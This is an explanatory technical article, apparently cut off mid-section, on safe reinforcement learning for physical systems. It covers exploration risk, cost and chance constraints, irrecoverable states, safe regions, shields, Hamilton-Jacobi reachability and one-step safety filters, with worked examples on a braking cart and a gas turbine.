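# Reinforcement learning that avoids unsafe states: one-step lookahead and safety controllers

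## Reinforcement learning and the danger of exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries an action, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used it to play video games, cool data centres and control robots. A bad trial does no harm in a video game, but on a physical robot it can wreck the machine or hurt a bystander. Bad trials are most common at the start, when the program has learned very little.

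Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to earn as much reward as possible in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. One family of methods predicts where each proposed action would lead before it reaches the motors, and switches to a trusted safety controller if the prediction shows danger.

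### States, actions and reward

For example, a small wheeled robot might have to cross a loading platform with an open edge on one side to reach a charging point. We can divide the floor into squares and let the robot move one square north, south, east or west at each step.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ) (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). S is the set of states, here the squares, and A is the set of actions, here the four moves. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a wet floor, for example, the action "east" might move the robot east nine times in ten and sideways once in ten. The reward r(s, a) might be −1 for every ordinary move, +20 for reaching the charger and −100 for going over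 the edge. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 three steps away counts as 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6, now.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that the learner is trying to improve is the task policy. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward it earns on average from there:

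V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following π.

If the robot had P and r in advance, it could compute the best policy without moving a wheel. Usually it has neither, and must estimate from experience. Q-learning is the classic way to do so. The learner keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule that changes an entry after each step:

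new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest entry in the next state s′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for "east" in some square is 2. The robot drives east, gets a reward of −1 for the move, and arrives in a square whose highest entry is 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value estimated from this move is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the entry becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

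Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Their main condition is that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often, and they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition in their setting. To meet this condition, the robot on the platform would have to drive off the edge infinitely often from every square that borders it.

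### How random exploration finds the edge

No learner runs forever, but practical learners approximate the condition by acting at random some of the time. The most common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest current entry. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". This is true of ε-greedy because, when it acts at random, it is as likely to choose the move over the edge as any other move.

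A standard textbook exercise has the same layout as the platform, with the shortest route running right along the edge. With ε = 0.1 and four moves, the robot randomly steps towards the drop with probability 0.1 / 4 = 2.5% at each square. If ten squares of the route border the edge, roughly 22% of crossings end in a fall. The exploring robot keeps falling even when the table is perfect, because Q-learning correctly ranks the edge route highest for a robot that never moves at random. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, counts its own random moves when it estimates values and settles on a longer route away from the edge, but it also has to fall before its estimates account for the drop.

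The deep Q-network, or DQN, extends the same method to larger systems by replacing the table with a neural network, which can handle more states than any table could hold. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, trained a DQN on the cart-pole, a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. Performance during training was erratic and sometimes got worse for a while, which they attributed partly to ε-greedy exploration.

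### Why a penalty comes too late

The robot receives a reward of −100 for a fall, but this penalty can't prevent the first falls because the robot learns about it only by falling. Suppose every entry starts at zero and α = 0.1. When the robot first drives off the edge from a given square, the entry for that move drops to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. Ordinary moves have a reward of −1 each, so their entries fall to −0.1 and lower as the robot tries them. Before the robot has found the charger, the untried move over the edge therefore has the highest entry in its square, and the greedy rule selects it. With ten squares along the edge, the robot must fall ten times before the penalty appears everywhere it should. A neural network needs fewer falls because it generalises from one fall to neighbouring squares, but it still can't learn about the penalty until the robot has fallen once.

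The problem is worse when the fall comes some time after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the robot has momentum, so that its speed is part of the state, and that at full speed beside the edge none of its four moves can stop it. A state like this, from which no choice of actions can rule out failure, is called an irrecoverable state. The mistake was the move that brought the robot there. But the update for that move uses the highest entry in the state it led to, which stays at zero until the robot has tried all four moves and fallen four times. The penalty reaches the earlier move only on the fifth visit, and the robot then falls again.

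*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that methods that write safety into the objective generally let the learner explore everything. They can be unsafe, especially at the start, and usually end with a safer policy that carries no formal guarantee. The missing guarantee matters because the learner weighs the penalty for a fall against the other rewards, and may still choose a risky route. Suppose a shortcut saves two moves, and a fall brings a penalty of 100 and also loses the reward of 20 at the charger. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut then has the higher expected return whenever fewer than about one crossing in sixty ends in a fall. The designer can raise the penalty, but has to guess by how much.

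Robots are commonly trained in simulation, where falls do no harm. This helps a great deal, but it does not remove the problem, because simulators differ from real machines. Schoellig and colleagues also point to work in which robots learn directly on hardware or continue to adapt after deployment.

### Three strengths of safety requirement

"Safe" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement between methods comes down to which one their designers had in mind.

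The weakest common requirement is a budget on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the usual five ingredients a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle, and a budget d. The task becomes:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Kushwaha and colleagues trace this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and explain the usual way of solving it. The learner maximises r − λc, where λ is the weight on cost. It raises λ when the expected cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ when the expected cost is below it. This means nobody has to guess the right size for the penalty, but λ rises only after the learner has incurred costs, so early training is still dangerous. The budget also limits only the average cost, so the best policy may choose between actions at random. If a risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, a cautious one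 has reward 4 and no cost, and the budget for the decision is 0.25, the best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) object in *CAPSULE* that a learner can therefore satisfy such a constraint and still take unsafe actions, provided they are rare.

A bound on the probability of failure is stricter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it a joint chance constraint:

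P( the system enters a failure state at any step from 0 to H ) ≤ δ,

where a failure state is one that the system must never enter, such as a collision or a fall, and H is the length of the run. To see how this differs from a budget, compare two robots over 100 runs. One has 50 collisions in a single run and none in the other 99. The other has one collision in each of 50 runs. Both average half a collision per run, yet the first fails in 1% of runs and the second in 50%. When the first failure ends the run and nothing is discounted, the two requirements coincide.

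Discounting can make a distant failure look unlikely. A common approach sets the cost to 1 on entering a failure state and treats the discounted total as the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen at step 500 is then assigned a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Per-step failure probabilities are even easier to misread, because a failure probability means little without the length of time it covers. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% risk of failure at each step, given that it has survived so far. Its probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it has about a 63% chance of failing within them. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. To keep the risk over those 100 seconds below 1%, the robot needs a per-step risk of about one in 100,000. Even at that rate, it would fail during about 94% of eight-hour shifts, each of which involves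 288,000 decisions.

An optimiser may also use up all the risk it is permitted. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that steer into failure because failing runs have a low cost. Over 1,000 simulated runs in the paper's simplest test environment, the standard controller's average cost was 0.96 for failing runs and 16.38 for safe ones. The paper's alternative optimises only the runs that stay safe. Its failing runs had an average cost of 6.85, so there was much less to gain by failing, but the average cost over all runs rose from 9.84 to 12.53.

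The strictest requirement is no failure at any step. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t, where ξ is a fixed limit such as a motor's maximum torque. The chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of steps, because 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that meet such a requirement both during and after training. The designer must supply a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, so these methods don't apply where no such model exists. The guarantee holds for a real robot only if the model is right.

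### The task policy proposes, a check decides

A learner cannot get this knowledge from experience before its first failure, so the usual design leaves the learner unchanged and puts the knowledge in separate components. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and a check predicts where it leads. If the action passes the check, the system executes it; otherwise, a safety controller substitutes its own. Some versions instead move the proposal to the nearest safe action, or remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The check and the replacement together form a safety filter. The filter does not depend on how the policy chose its action, so an untrained policy that acts at random gets the same protection as a fully trained one.

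Schoellig and colleagues added a filter to their cart-pole learner and required the cart to stay between positions −1 and 2.4. The filtered learner kept the cart within these limits and reached high scores after fewer interactions than the unfiltered one. This one small benchmark shows that a filter need not slow learning down, but not how often avoiding unsafe states speeds it up.

The design developed over about three decades. In the 1990s researchers worked mainly on the objective. Matthias Heger's 1994 variant of Q-learning, which García and Fernández describe, tracks the worst outcome of an action instead of the average, and it proved extremely pessimistic in a later test. In 2008 Alexander Hans and colleagues, working on industrial plant control, combined a function that rates how safe a state is with a backup policy that leads the plant out of critical states. They tested this on a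 simplified gas turbine. Deep learning then made it realistic to train policies on physical robots, and Krasowski and colleagues note that this raised the demand for formal guarantees.

Schoellig and colleagues now separate safety filters from "relaxed" formulations such as the cost budget, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the same distinction. Filters differ in how they represent the set of states in which the system can remain safe. Reachability methods compute that set in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Barrier functions describe a safe set, often a smaller one, with a formula that is quick to evaluate but hard to find. Predictive filters do not compute the set and instead search at every step for a way to reach safety. For robots, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon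 Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) lists barrier-based filters alongside another approach, which trains a predictor of failure from data and switches to a recovery behaviour when the predicted risk is high. Such a predictor can work without an explicit model of the machine, but it will sometimes miss an unsafe action, so its protection is at best probabilistic.

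## Unsafe states, irrecoverable states and safe regions

A check that detects only failure states would reject an action one step too late, when the robot was already at full speed beside the edge. The check must also keep the robot out of irrecoverable states, which can be hard to recognise.

### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out definitions for this purpose. They assumed that damage to a plant shows up as a very low reward, so they chose a limit τ and called a transition fatal if its reward is below τ. From this they defined three kinds of state:

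- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never happen from there on.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

When the reward depends only on the state the system enters, a fatal transition is a move into a failure state. "Supercritical" means the same as "irrecoverable". On the platform, a slow robot next to the edge is in a critical state because one of its four moves takes it over the edge, while a slow robot in the middle is in a safe state. A safety filter matters only in critical states, since every action is acceptable in a safe state and none is acceptable in a supercritical one.

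The word "guarantee" makes the definition strict. If a wet floor gives every move from a square even a 1% chance of ending in a fall, that square is supercritical.

For safe exploration, Hans and colleagues also require that the learner start in a safe state and that a safe policy exist. They define a safe policy as one that takes the learner from every critical state to a safe state in finitely many steps and then moves it only between safe states. This is stricter than avoiding failure. A robot on a catwalk one square wide can avoid ever falling if it drives carefully, but it has no safe policy in this sense because every square is critical.

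The condition on the starting state matters in practice. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated race car 540 times with a planner that accepts only manoeuvres it can prove safe over a short horizon. It crashed in 26 runs. In 25 of them, the car had started very close to the track boundary and the planner never found a safe manoeuvre, which the researchers take as a strong sign that none existed.

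### A turbine that is already lost

The gas turbine on which Hans and colleagues tested their ideas is a simulation called BurnSim. The operator wants high power, but a turbine running at high power can develop a vibration in its combustion chamber, called humming, that damages it. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the controller can cut the fuel by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05. The humming and the reward then follow from the new fuel level:

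new h = max( 2 × new f × old h, new f / 5 )

reward = 4 × (new f)² − ( (new h − new f / 5) / 5 )²

The limit τ is −1. Above a fuel level of 0.5 the humming grows at every step, and below 0.5 it falls towards its minimum of f/5. But fuel changes slowly, so a turbine at 0.9 needs eight steps to reach 0.5, and the humming keeps growing during those steps.

Suppose the turbine has just reached fuel 0.9 and humming 2. The reward for arriving there is 3.11, more than two and a half times the average that the best possible policy earns in the long run. The controller now cuts fuel at every step:

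| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.16 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 11.42 | −3.13 |

The fourth transition is fatal, and no other sequence of actions would have avoided a fatal transition. Cutting at every step keeps the fuel level, and so the humming, as low as possible throughout, so after four steps the humming is at least 11.42 whatever the controller does. Even at full fuel, where the reward for power is greatest, that much humming gives a reward of 4 − ((11.42 − 0.2)/5)² ≈ −1.04, which is below the limit.

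The state with fuel 0.9 and humming 2 is therefore supercritical, although this cannot be seen from its reward. The same calculation for other starting points shows that, at fuel 0.9, the turbine can recover only if the humming is below about 0.73. At a humming of 1, the turbine cannot recover either, yet the reward on arrival is 3.21, even higher than at 2.

### Maximising the worst reward

A learner exploring the turbine needs a way to tell these states apart and a policy that can lead it out of danger. Ordinary Q-learning is poorly suited to finding such a policy because it maximizes the sum of rewards. Suppose one course of action gives rewards of 3, 3, −2 and 3, and another gives 1 four times. Q-learning ranks the first higher, with a total of 7 against 4 before discounting, even though its third transition is fatal.

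Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, the relation between the value of an action and the value of what comes after it that underlies Q-learning. Their version maximises the smallest reward still to come:

Q(s, a) = min over possible next states s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The value of an action is the lower of its immediate reward and the worst reward the controller will receive later if it acts as well as it can. If several next states are possible, the action's value is the lowest over those states. In the example above, the two courses of action now have values of −2 and 1, so the policy takes the second. For the turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 2, the best action has a value of about −14.2, which is the reward on the eighth step of continuous cutting, when the humming is at its peak.

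If no reward is ever below −100, setting every Q-value to −100 satisfies the equation, because the minimum of −100 and anything larger is −100. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor below 1, which has only one solution, this equation has many. Hans and colleagues therefore specify a "non-trivial" solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, noting that the update is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different initial guesses together. Jaime Fisac and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by adding a discount factor. In a finite model, a simpler remedy is to start with values that are too high and let the updates lower them until they stop at the largest solution, which is the correct one.

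The policy that follows these values is the backup policy, an early form of the safety controller. It takes over when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state and cannot determine which actions are safe, and returns the system to familiar states. If the plant already has a cautious controller, that controller can serve as the backup policy instead.

A separate component, the safety function, checks each proposed action by estimating the lowest reward the system would receive if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. The action passes if the estimate is at least τ. The safety function usually cannot be written down in advance, so the learner fits it to data as it explores. For the turbine, Hans and colleagues fitted a quadratic function of fuel and humming. Because the estimate depends on the backup policy, a poor policy will make the check reject actions from which a better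 policy could have recovered.

Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used a hand-written backup policy that raises fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and cuts it otherwise. This soon holds the fuel between 0.4 and 0.45, where the humming falls by 28% every two steps until it reaches its minimum. In the second, the learner derived its backup policy from a recording of a teacher operating the turbine for 324 transitions. Neither learner caused a fatal transition, and both explored large parts of the region that was safe to explore, though the second explored less of it. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short recording, which produced a weaker backup policy and so led the check to reject actions too early.

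The smaller area had little effect on the average reward of policies trained on the collected data. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which uses a neural network to generalise between states, reached an average reward of 1.166 in both experiments, equal to the optimum to three decimals. Dynamic programming with a simpler form of generalisation reached 1.164 and 1.132.

This is encouraging, but the turbine has only two state variables and behaves deterministically. The safety function is also a fitted estimate with no bound on its error, so the clean record in these runs does not guarantee safety in others. Hans and colleagues listed random dynamics, larger state spaces and the error of the safety function as open questions.

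### Safe regions and the braking cart

To get a guarantee, engineers start from sets of states. A set C of non-failure states is a safe region if:

for every state s in C, there is an action a such that every possible next state is also in C.

Control theorists call such a set controlled-invariant. A system that starts in C can stay there for ever by always choosing such an action, and it then never fails because C contains no failure states. Each state in C needs only one such action, so other actions may leave C.

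The union of two safe regions is also a safe region. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the two regions, and the action that keeps the system in that region also keeps it in the union. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) point out in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that there is therefore exactly one largest safe region, which contains all the others. It consists of the states that Hans and colleagues call safe and critical. Every state outside it is either a failure state or irrecoverable.

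Consider a cart rolling straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. Its brakes can slow it by at most b = 2 m/s², and it fails if it hits the wall while still moving. From speed v, the cart needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the largest safe region is:

d ≥ v² / (2b)

At 4 m/s the cart needs 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, it is in an irrecoverable state, because even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall one second later at 2 m/s.

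We can check that this set is a safe region. After t seconds of full braking, d has fallen by vt − bt²/2. The stopping distance has fallen by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b). The margin between d and the stopping distance therefore stays constant until the cart stops, so a cart that starts inside the region stays inside it.

The cart has many smaller safe regions too. One is the set of states in which it stands still. Another is d ≥ v²/2, which we get by assuming that the cart never brakes harder than 1 m/s². A filter based on this region is just as safe, but it makes a cart travelling at 4 m/s start braking 8 metres from the wall instead of 4.

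These dynamics, in which the controller sets the acceleration, are called the double integrator. Researchers often use them to test methods because the right answer is known. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), for example, uses them to measure how accurately a neural network can learn the safe set.

### Computing the largest safe region by deletion

Most systems have no formula like the cart's, but if the model is finite, a simple procedure finds the largest safe region:

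1. Start with all the non-failure states.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to keep the system among the remaining states.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Take a cart on a track of squares, with a distance of 0 to 6 squares from the wall and a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it first moves forward by its current speed and then lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one. It crashes if it has to move further than the distance it has left. There are 28 non-failure states. The table gives the round in which the procedure deletes each one:

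| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 | 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | stays |

Round 1 deletes the six states in which the next move is a crash. Round 2 deletes three more, including distance 2 at speed 2, because even a braking cart moves from there to distance 0 at speed 1, which round 1 deleted. Round 3 deletes distance 5 at speed 3, because the best the cart can do from there is reach distance 2 at speed 2. Round 4 deletes nothing, so the remaining 18 states are the largest safe region. At speed 3 the cart needs 6 squares to stop, more than the 4.5 given by v²/(2b) with b = 1, because it travels for a whole step at its old speed before the brakes take effect.

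After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the cart can avoid failure for at least k steps. Stopping early is therefore dangerous. After two rounds, for example, the list still includes the state with distance 5 and speed 3, from which the cart is certain to crash on its third move. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls this kind of procedure "outside-in" and contrasts it with "inside-out" methods, which start from a small known safe region and enlarge it. An inside-out method can stop at any time and still return a safe region, though it may be small.

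In a finite model, the procedure always ends because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With continuous states, it may go on forever. Liu and colleagues note that the sets still converge to the largest safe region under mild conditions, and *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) proves this for systems that switch between several modes, if the set of allowed states is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary space).

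The result depends heavily on what the model treats as possible. Suppose the brakes of the cart on the squares fail at random in one step out of ten. They could then fail several times in a row, so there is some chance of a crash, however small, from any moving state. The procedure therefore deletes every state with a positive speed and leaves only the seven states at rest. A filter based on these would never let the cart move.

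One way around this is to describe uncertainty with bounds instead of probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' definition of the safe region, the chosen action must keep the system inside it for every disturbance in a given set. If we know that a real cart's brakes always deliver at least 1.5 m/s², the safe region becomes d ≥ v²/3, and the cart can move freely as long as it keeps a little more distance. They also show that from any state outside the largest safe region, some sequence of allowed disturbances forces a failure within a finite number of steps, whatever the controller does.

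### Shields: the same computation on a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this computation into reinforcement learning. Its shield is a safety filter computed in advance from a finite model. The paper describes the computation as a game in which the controller picks actions and an imaginary opponent picks the outcomes from those the model allows. The controller loses if the game ever reaches a failure state. The states from which it can always win form the largest safe region, which the paper calls the "winning region". In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead into the winning region whatever the opponent does.

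Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the valve may move depends on how recently it last moved, so the model's state includes this as well as the water level. The resulting game has 602 states.

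The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres, which would take the level from 93 to 99, the highest safe level in the model. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres and the lowest safe level is 1. Nobody had to work out these thresholds by hand, and both lie well inside the physical limits.

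Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some system consistent with the model, that action could lead to failure no matter what the controller did afterwards. The model can be much coarser than reality and leave out everything that does not affect safety, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real tank behaves in a way that the model excludes.

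Shields can also work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes a risk for each action, which is the probability that the system eventually fails if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold the user chooses. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky actions.

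Allowing a small risk lets the cart with unreliable brakes move again. At speed 1 and distance 1, the cart crashes if its brakes fail once, so the risk is 10%. At distance 2, it crashes only if they fail twice in a row, so the risk is 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the cart may travel at speed 1 if it is at least two squares from the wall. However, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can grow with the length of the run.

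Pranger and Könighofer observe that researchers have studied shields extensively in theory but seldom use them in practice. They blame a shortage of convenient software, which their library addresses, and the effort of writing a model. Writing a model still takes effort, because the user has to describe the system in a specialised modelling language and decide which details matter for safety.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

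Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the computation to continuous states and continuous time. It begins with a function ℓ(x) that is negative in failure states and otherwise measures how far the system is from failure. For the braking cart we can use the distance to the wall, ℓ = d. The value V(x) is then the smallest ℓ that the system will ever reach from x if the controller does its best and any disturbances do their worst. The largest safe region is the set where V(x) ≥ 0. For a cart moving towards the wall:

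V(d, v) = d − v² / (2b)

This is the distance left when the cart has stopped. At 6 metres and 4 m/s it is 2 metres. At 3 metres and 4 m/s it is −1 metre, so the cart is in an irrecoverable state.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for V as:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }

This has the same form as the equation of Hans and colleagues, with distance from failure in place of the reward. As the time steps shrink to zero, it turns into a partial differential equation:

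min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of min over w of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) } = 0

Here u is the control, w is the disturbance and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For the cart, with u as the deceleration and no disturbance, this rate is −v + uv/b. Under full braking (u = b), the rate is zero, so the margin stays constant and the equation holds. At 4 m/s with a gentler deceleration of 1 m/s², the rate is −2, so the cart loses margin at 2 metres per second. The solution therefore gives the best emergency action as well as the safe region.

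Engineers often set a time limit T and compute the complement of the safe region. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) defines this "backward reachable tube" as the set of states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure within T, whatever the controller does. The tube grows as T increases, just as the list of deleted states grows with each round on the grid.

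Few such equations have a solution that can be written as a formula, so a computer solves them on a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With M points along each axis and n variables, the grid has Mⁿ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates this for M = 101. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which takes several terabytes to store at one number per point. A robot arm usually has at least two variables per joint, a position and a speed, so an arm with three joints has at least six. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit for grid solutions at six variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot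 Navigation* (2026) puts it at roughly five or six.

Gould and colleagues ran into this limit with their race car. A model with three state variables took more than 38 hours to solve on a powerful workstation. For a more realistic model with six, they had to use a coarser grid, and it still took more than 115 hours and produced a 2.4-gigabyte file. At four bytes per value, that is fewer than 30 points along each axis. The controller had to interpolate between these widely spaced points, and it crashed the simulated car before completing three laps.

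Faster hardware and software help with small problems. Weekly and Bayen solved a standard pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, fast enough to recompute the safe region continuously as conditions change. Their grid had only about 133,000 points, so this time is not directly comparable to the car's 38 hours. With four variables, they needed 16 milliseconds for 31 points per axis and 220 milliseconds for 51. They say that "we only move the constants" and that the exponential growth is unchanged.

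Even a fine grid gives only an approximate solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact one would require infinitely fine steps in space and time. The errors matter most near the boundary of the safe region, where a small error can make an irrecoverable state appear safe. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

Beyond about six dimensions, designers have to accept some compromise or exploit special structure in the system. Liu and colleagues exploit the structure of linear systems whose controls act after a delay. The computation must account for commands that have not yet taken effect, and it quickly becomes impossible if each one is treated as a state variable. They prove that the largest safe region can be recovered from a system with no more variables than the original, however long the delay. For a quadrotor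 with ten state variables, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports that computing the true solution on a grid is infeasible, and uses a neural network to approximate it.

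## Looking one step ahead

A filter that already has a safe region needs very little foresight. It predicts where the proposed action leads in one step and tests whether that next state is in the region. Many published methods also predict a single step but ask a weaker question, namely whether the next state is a failure. Both are one-step checks, but they give very different protection:

- The failure check accepts an action if no possible next state is a failure state.
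- The region check accepts an action if every possible next state lies in a chosen safe region C.

### Why the region check is enough

If a system starts in C and its filter executes only actions that pass the region check, it never fails. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

The system is in C at step 0 by assumption. Suppose it is in C at step t. Because C is a safe region, at least one action is certain to keep the system in C, so the filter always has an action it can execute. The action it executes has passed the check, so the system is still in C at step t + 1. The system is therefore in C at every step, and because C contains no failure states, it never reaches one.

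The proof holds for runs of any length and for any task policy. As with a shield, the model has to be correct. The filter must also be able to find an action that passes when the policy's proposed action fails.

The same argument doesn't work for the failure check, because a state that passes it may be irrecoverable. The failure check is enough only if there are no such states, for instance when a robot moves so slowly that it can stop within one step.

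Krasowski and colleagues prove a more general version. In their definition, an action is safe if the next state meets the safety specification and has at least one safe action. This definition is recursive, so testing the next state covers the whole future. In a run of fixed length, the last state needs no safe action. The check may reject some safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

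*Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) gives a small example of the failure check going wrong. An object has a position and a speed, which must both stay between −1 and 1. At each step the position changes by the current speed, and the controller can change the speed by up to 0.5. The object starts at position 0.5 with speed 0.4. A controller that checks only the next state, and otherwise uses as little effort as possible, does nothing, because the next position is 0.9, which is within the limits. The position after that is 1.3, whatever the controller does. Cutting the speed by 0.4 at the start would have brought the object to rest at 0.9, where it could have stayed indefinitely, and a cut of 0.3 would also have been enough to keep it within the limits.

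### The cart in steps of a tenth of a second

The braking cart, whose largest safe region is d ≥ v²/4, shows how late the failure check can be. Suppose that every 0.1 s the controller chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², coast, or brake fully at 2 m/s².

At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, one step of acceleration takes the cart 0.41 m forward and raises its speed to 4.2 m/s. It then has 4.59 m left and needs 4.2²/4 = 4.41 m to stop, so the region check accepts. One step later the choice is much narrower:

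| State | Action | Distance left after the step | Distance needed to stop | Region check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, 4 m/s | accelerate | 4.59 m | 4.41 m | accepts |
| 4.59 m, 4.2 m/s | accelerate | 4.16 m | 4.84 m | refuses |
| 4.59 m, 4.2 m/s | coast | 4.17 m | 4.41 m | refuses |
| 4.59 m, 4.2 m/s | brake fully | 4.18 m | 4.00 m | accepts |

Full braking keeps the spare distance at 0.18 m. It remains the only action that passes until the speed drops to 1.8 m/s, with 0.99 m left. At that speed, one step of coasting covers 0.18 m, exactly the spare distance.

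If the same cart has a failure check and a task policy that always accelerates, it is in an irrecoverable state after 0.2 s, with 4.16 m left and 4.84 m needed to stop. The check still accepts acceleration until 0.9 s, when the cart is 0.59 m from the wall at 5.8 m/s and would need 8.41 m to stop. Even if the filter brakes fully from then on, the cart hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s.

The failure check comes so late because it uses only the next position, which the action barely affects. Starting 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the cart is 4.59 m away after one step of acceleration and 4.61 m away after one step of full braking. A force changes the speed first, and that change takes time to affect the position much.

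### The safety layer: a learned one-step check

The region check requires a model and a safe region, and many machines have neither. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) addresses such machines, for example the cooling system of a data centre. These systems usually have logs of past operation and sensor readings that change smoothly. The paper uses both to build a "safety layer", which combines a failure check based on a learned prediction with a formula that moves a rejected action to the nearest acceptable one.

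The layer monitors one or more safety signals. A safety signal c is a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that must not exceed a limit C. The layer predicts its next value as:

next c ≈ c + g(s) · a

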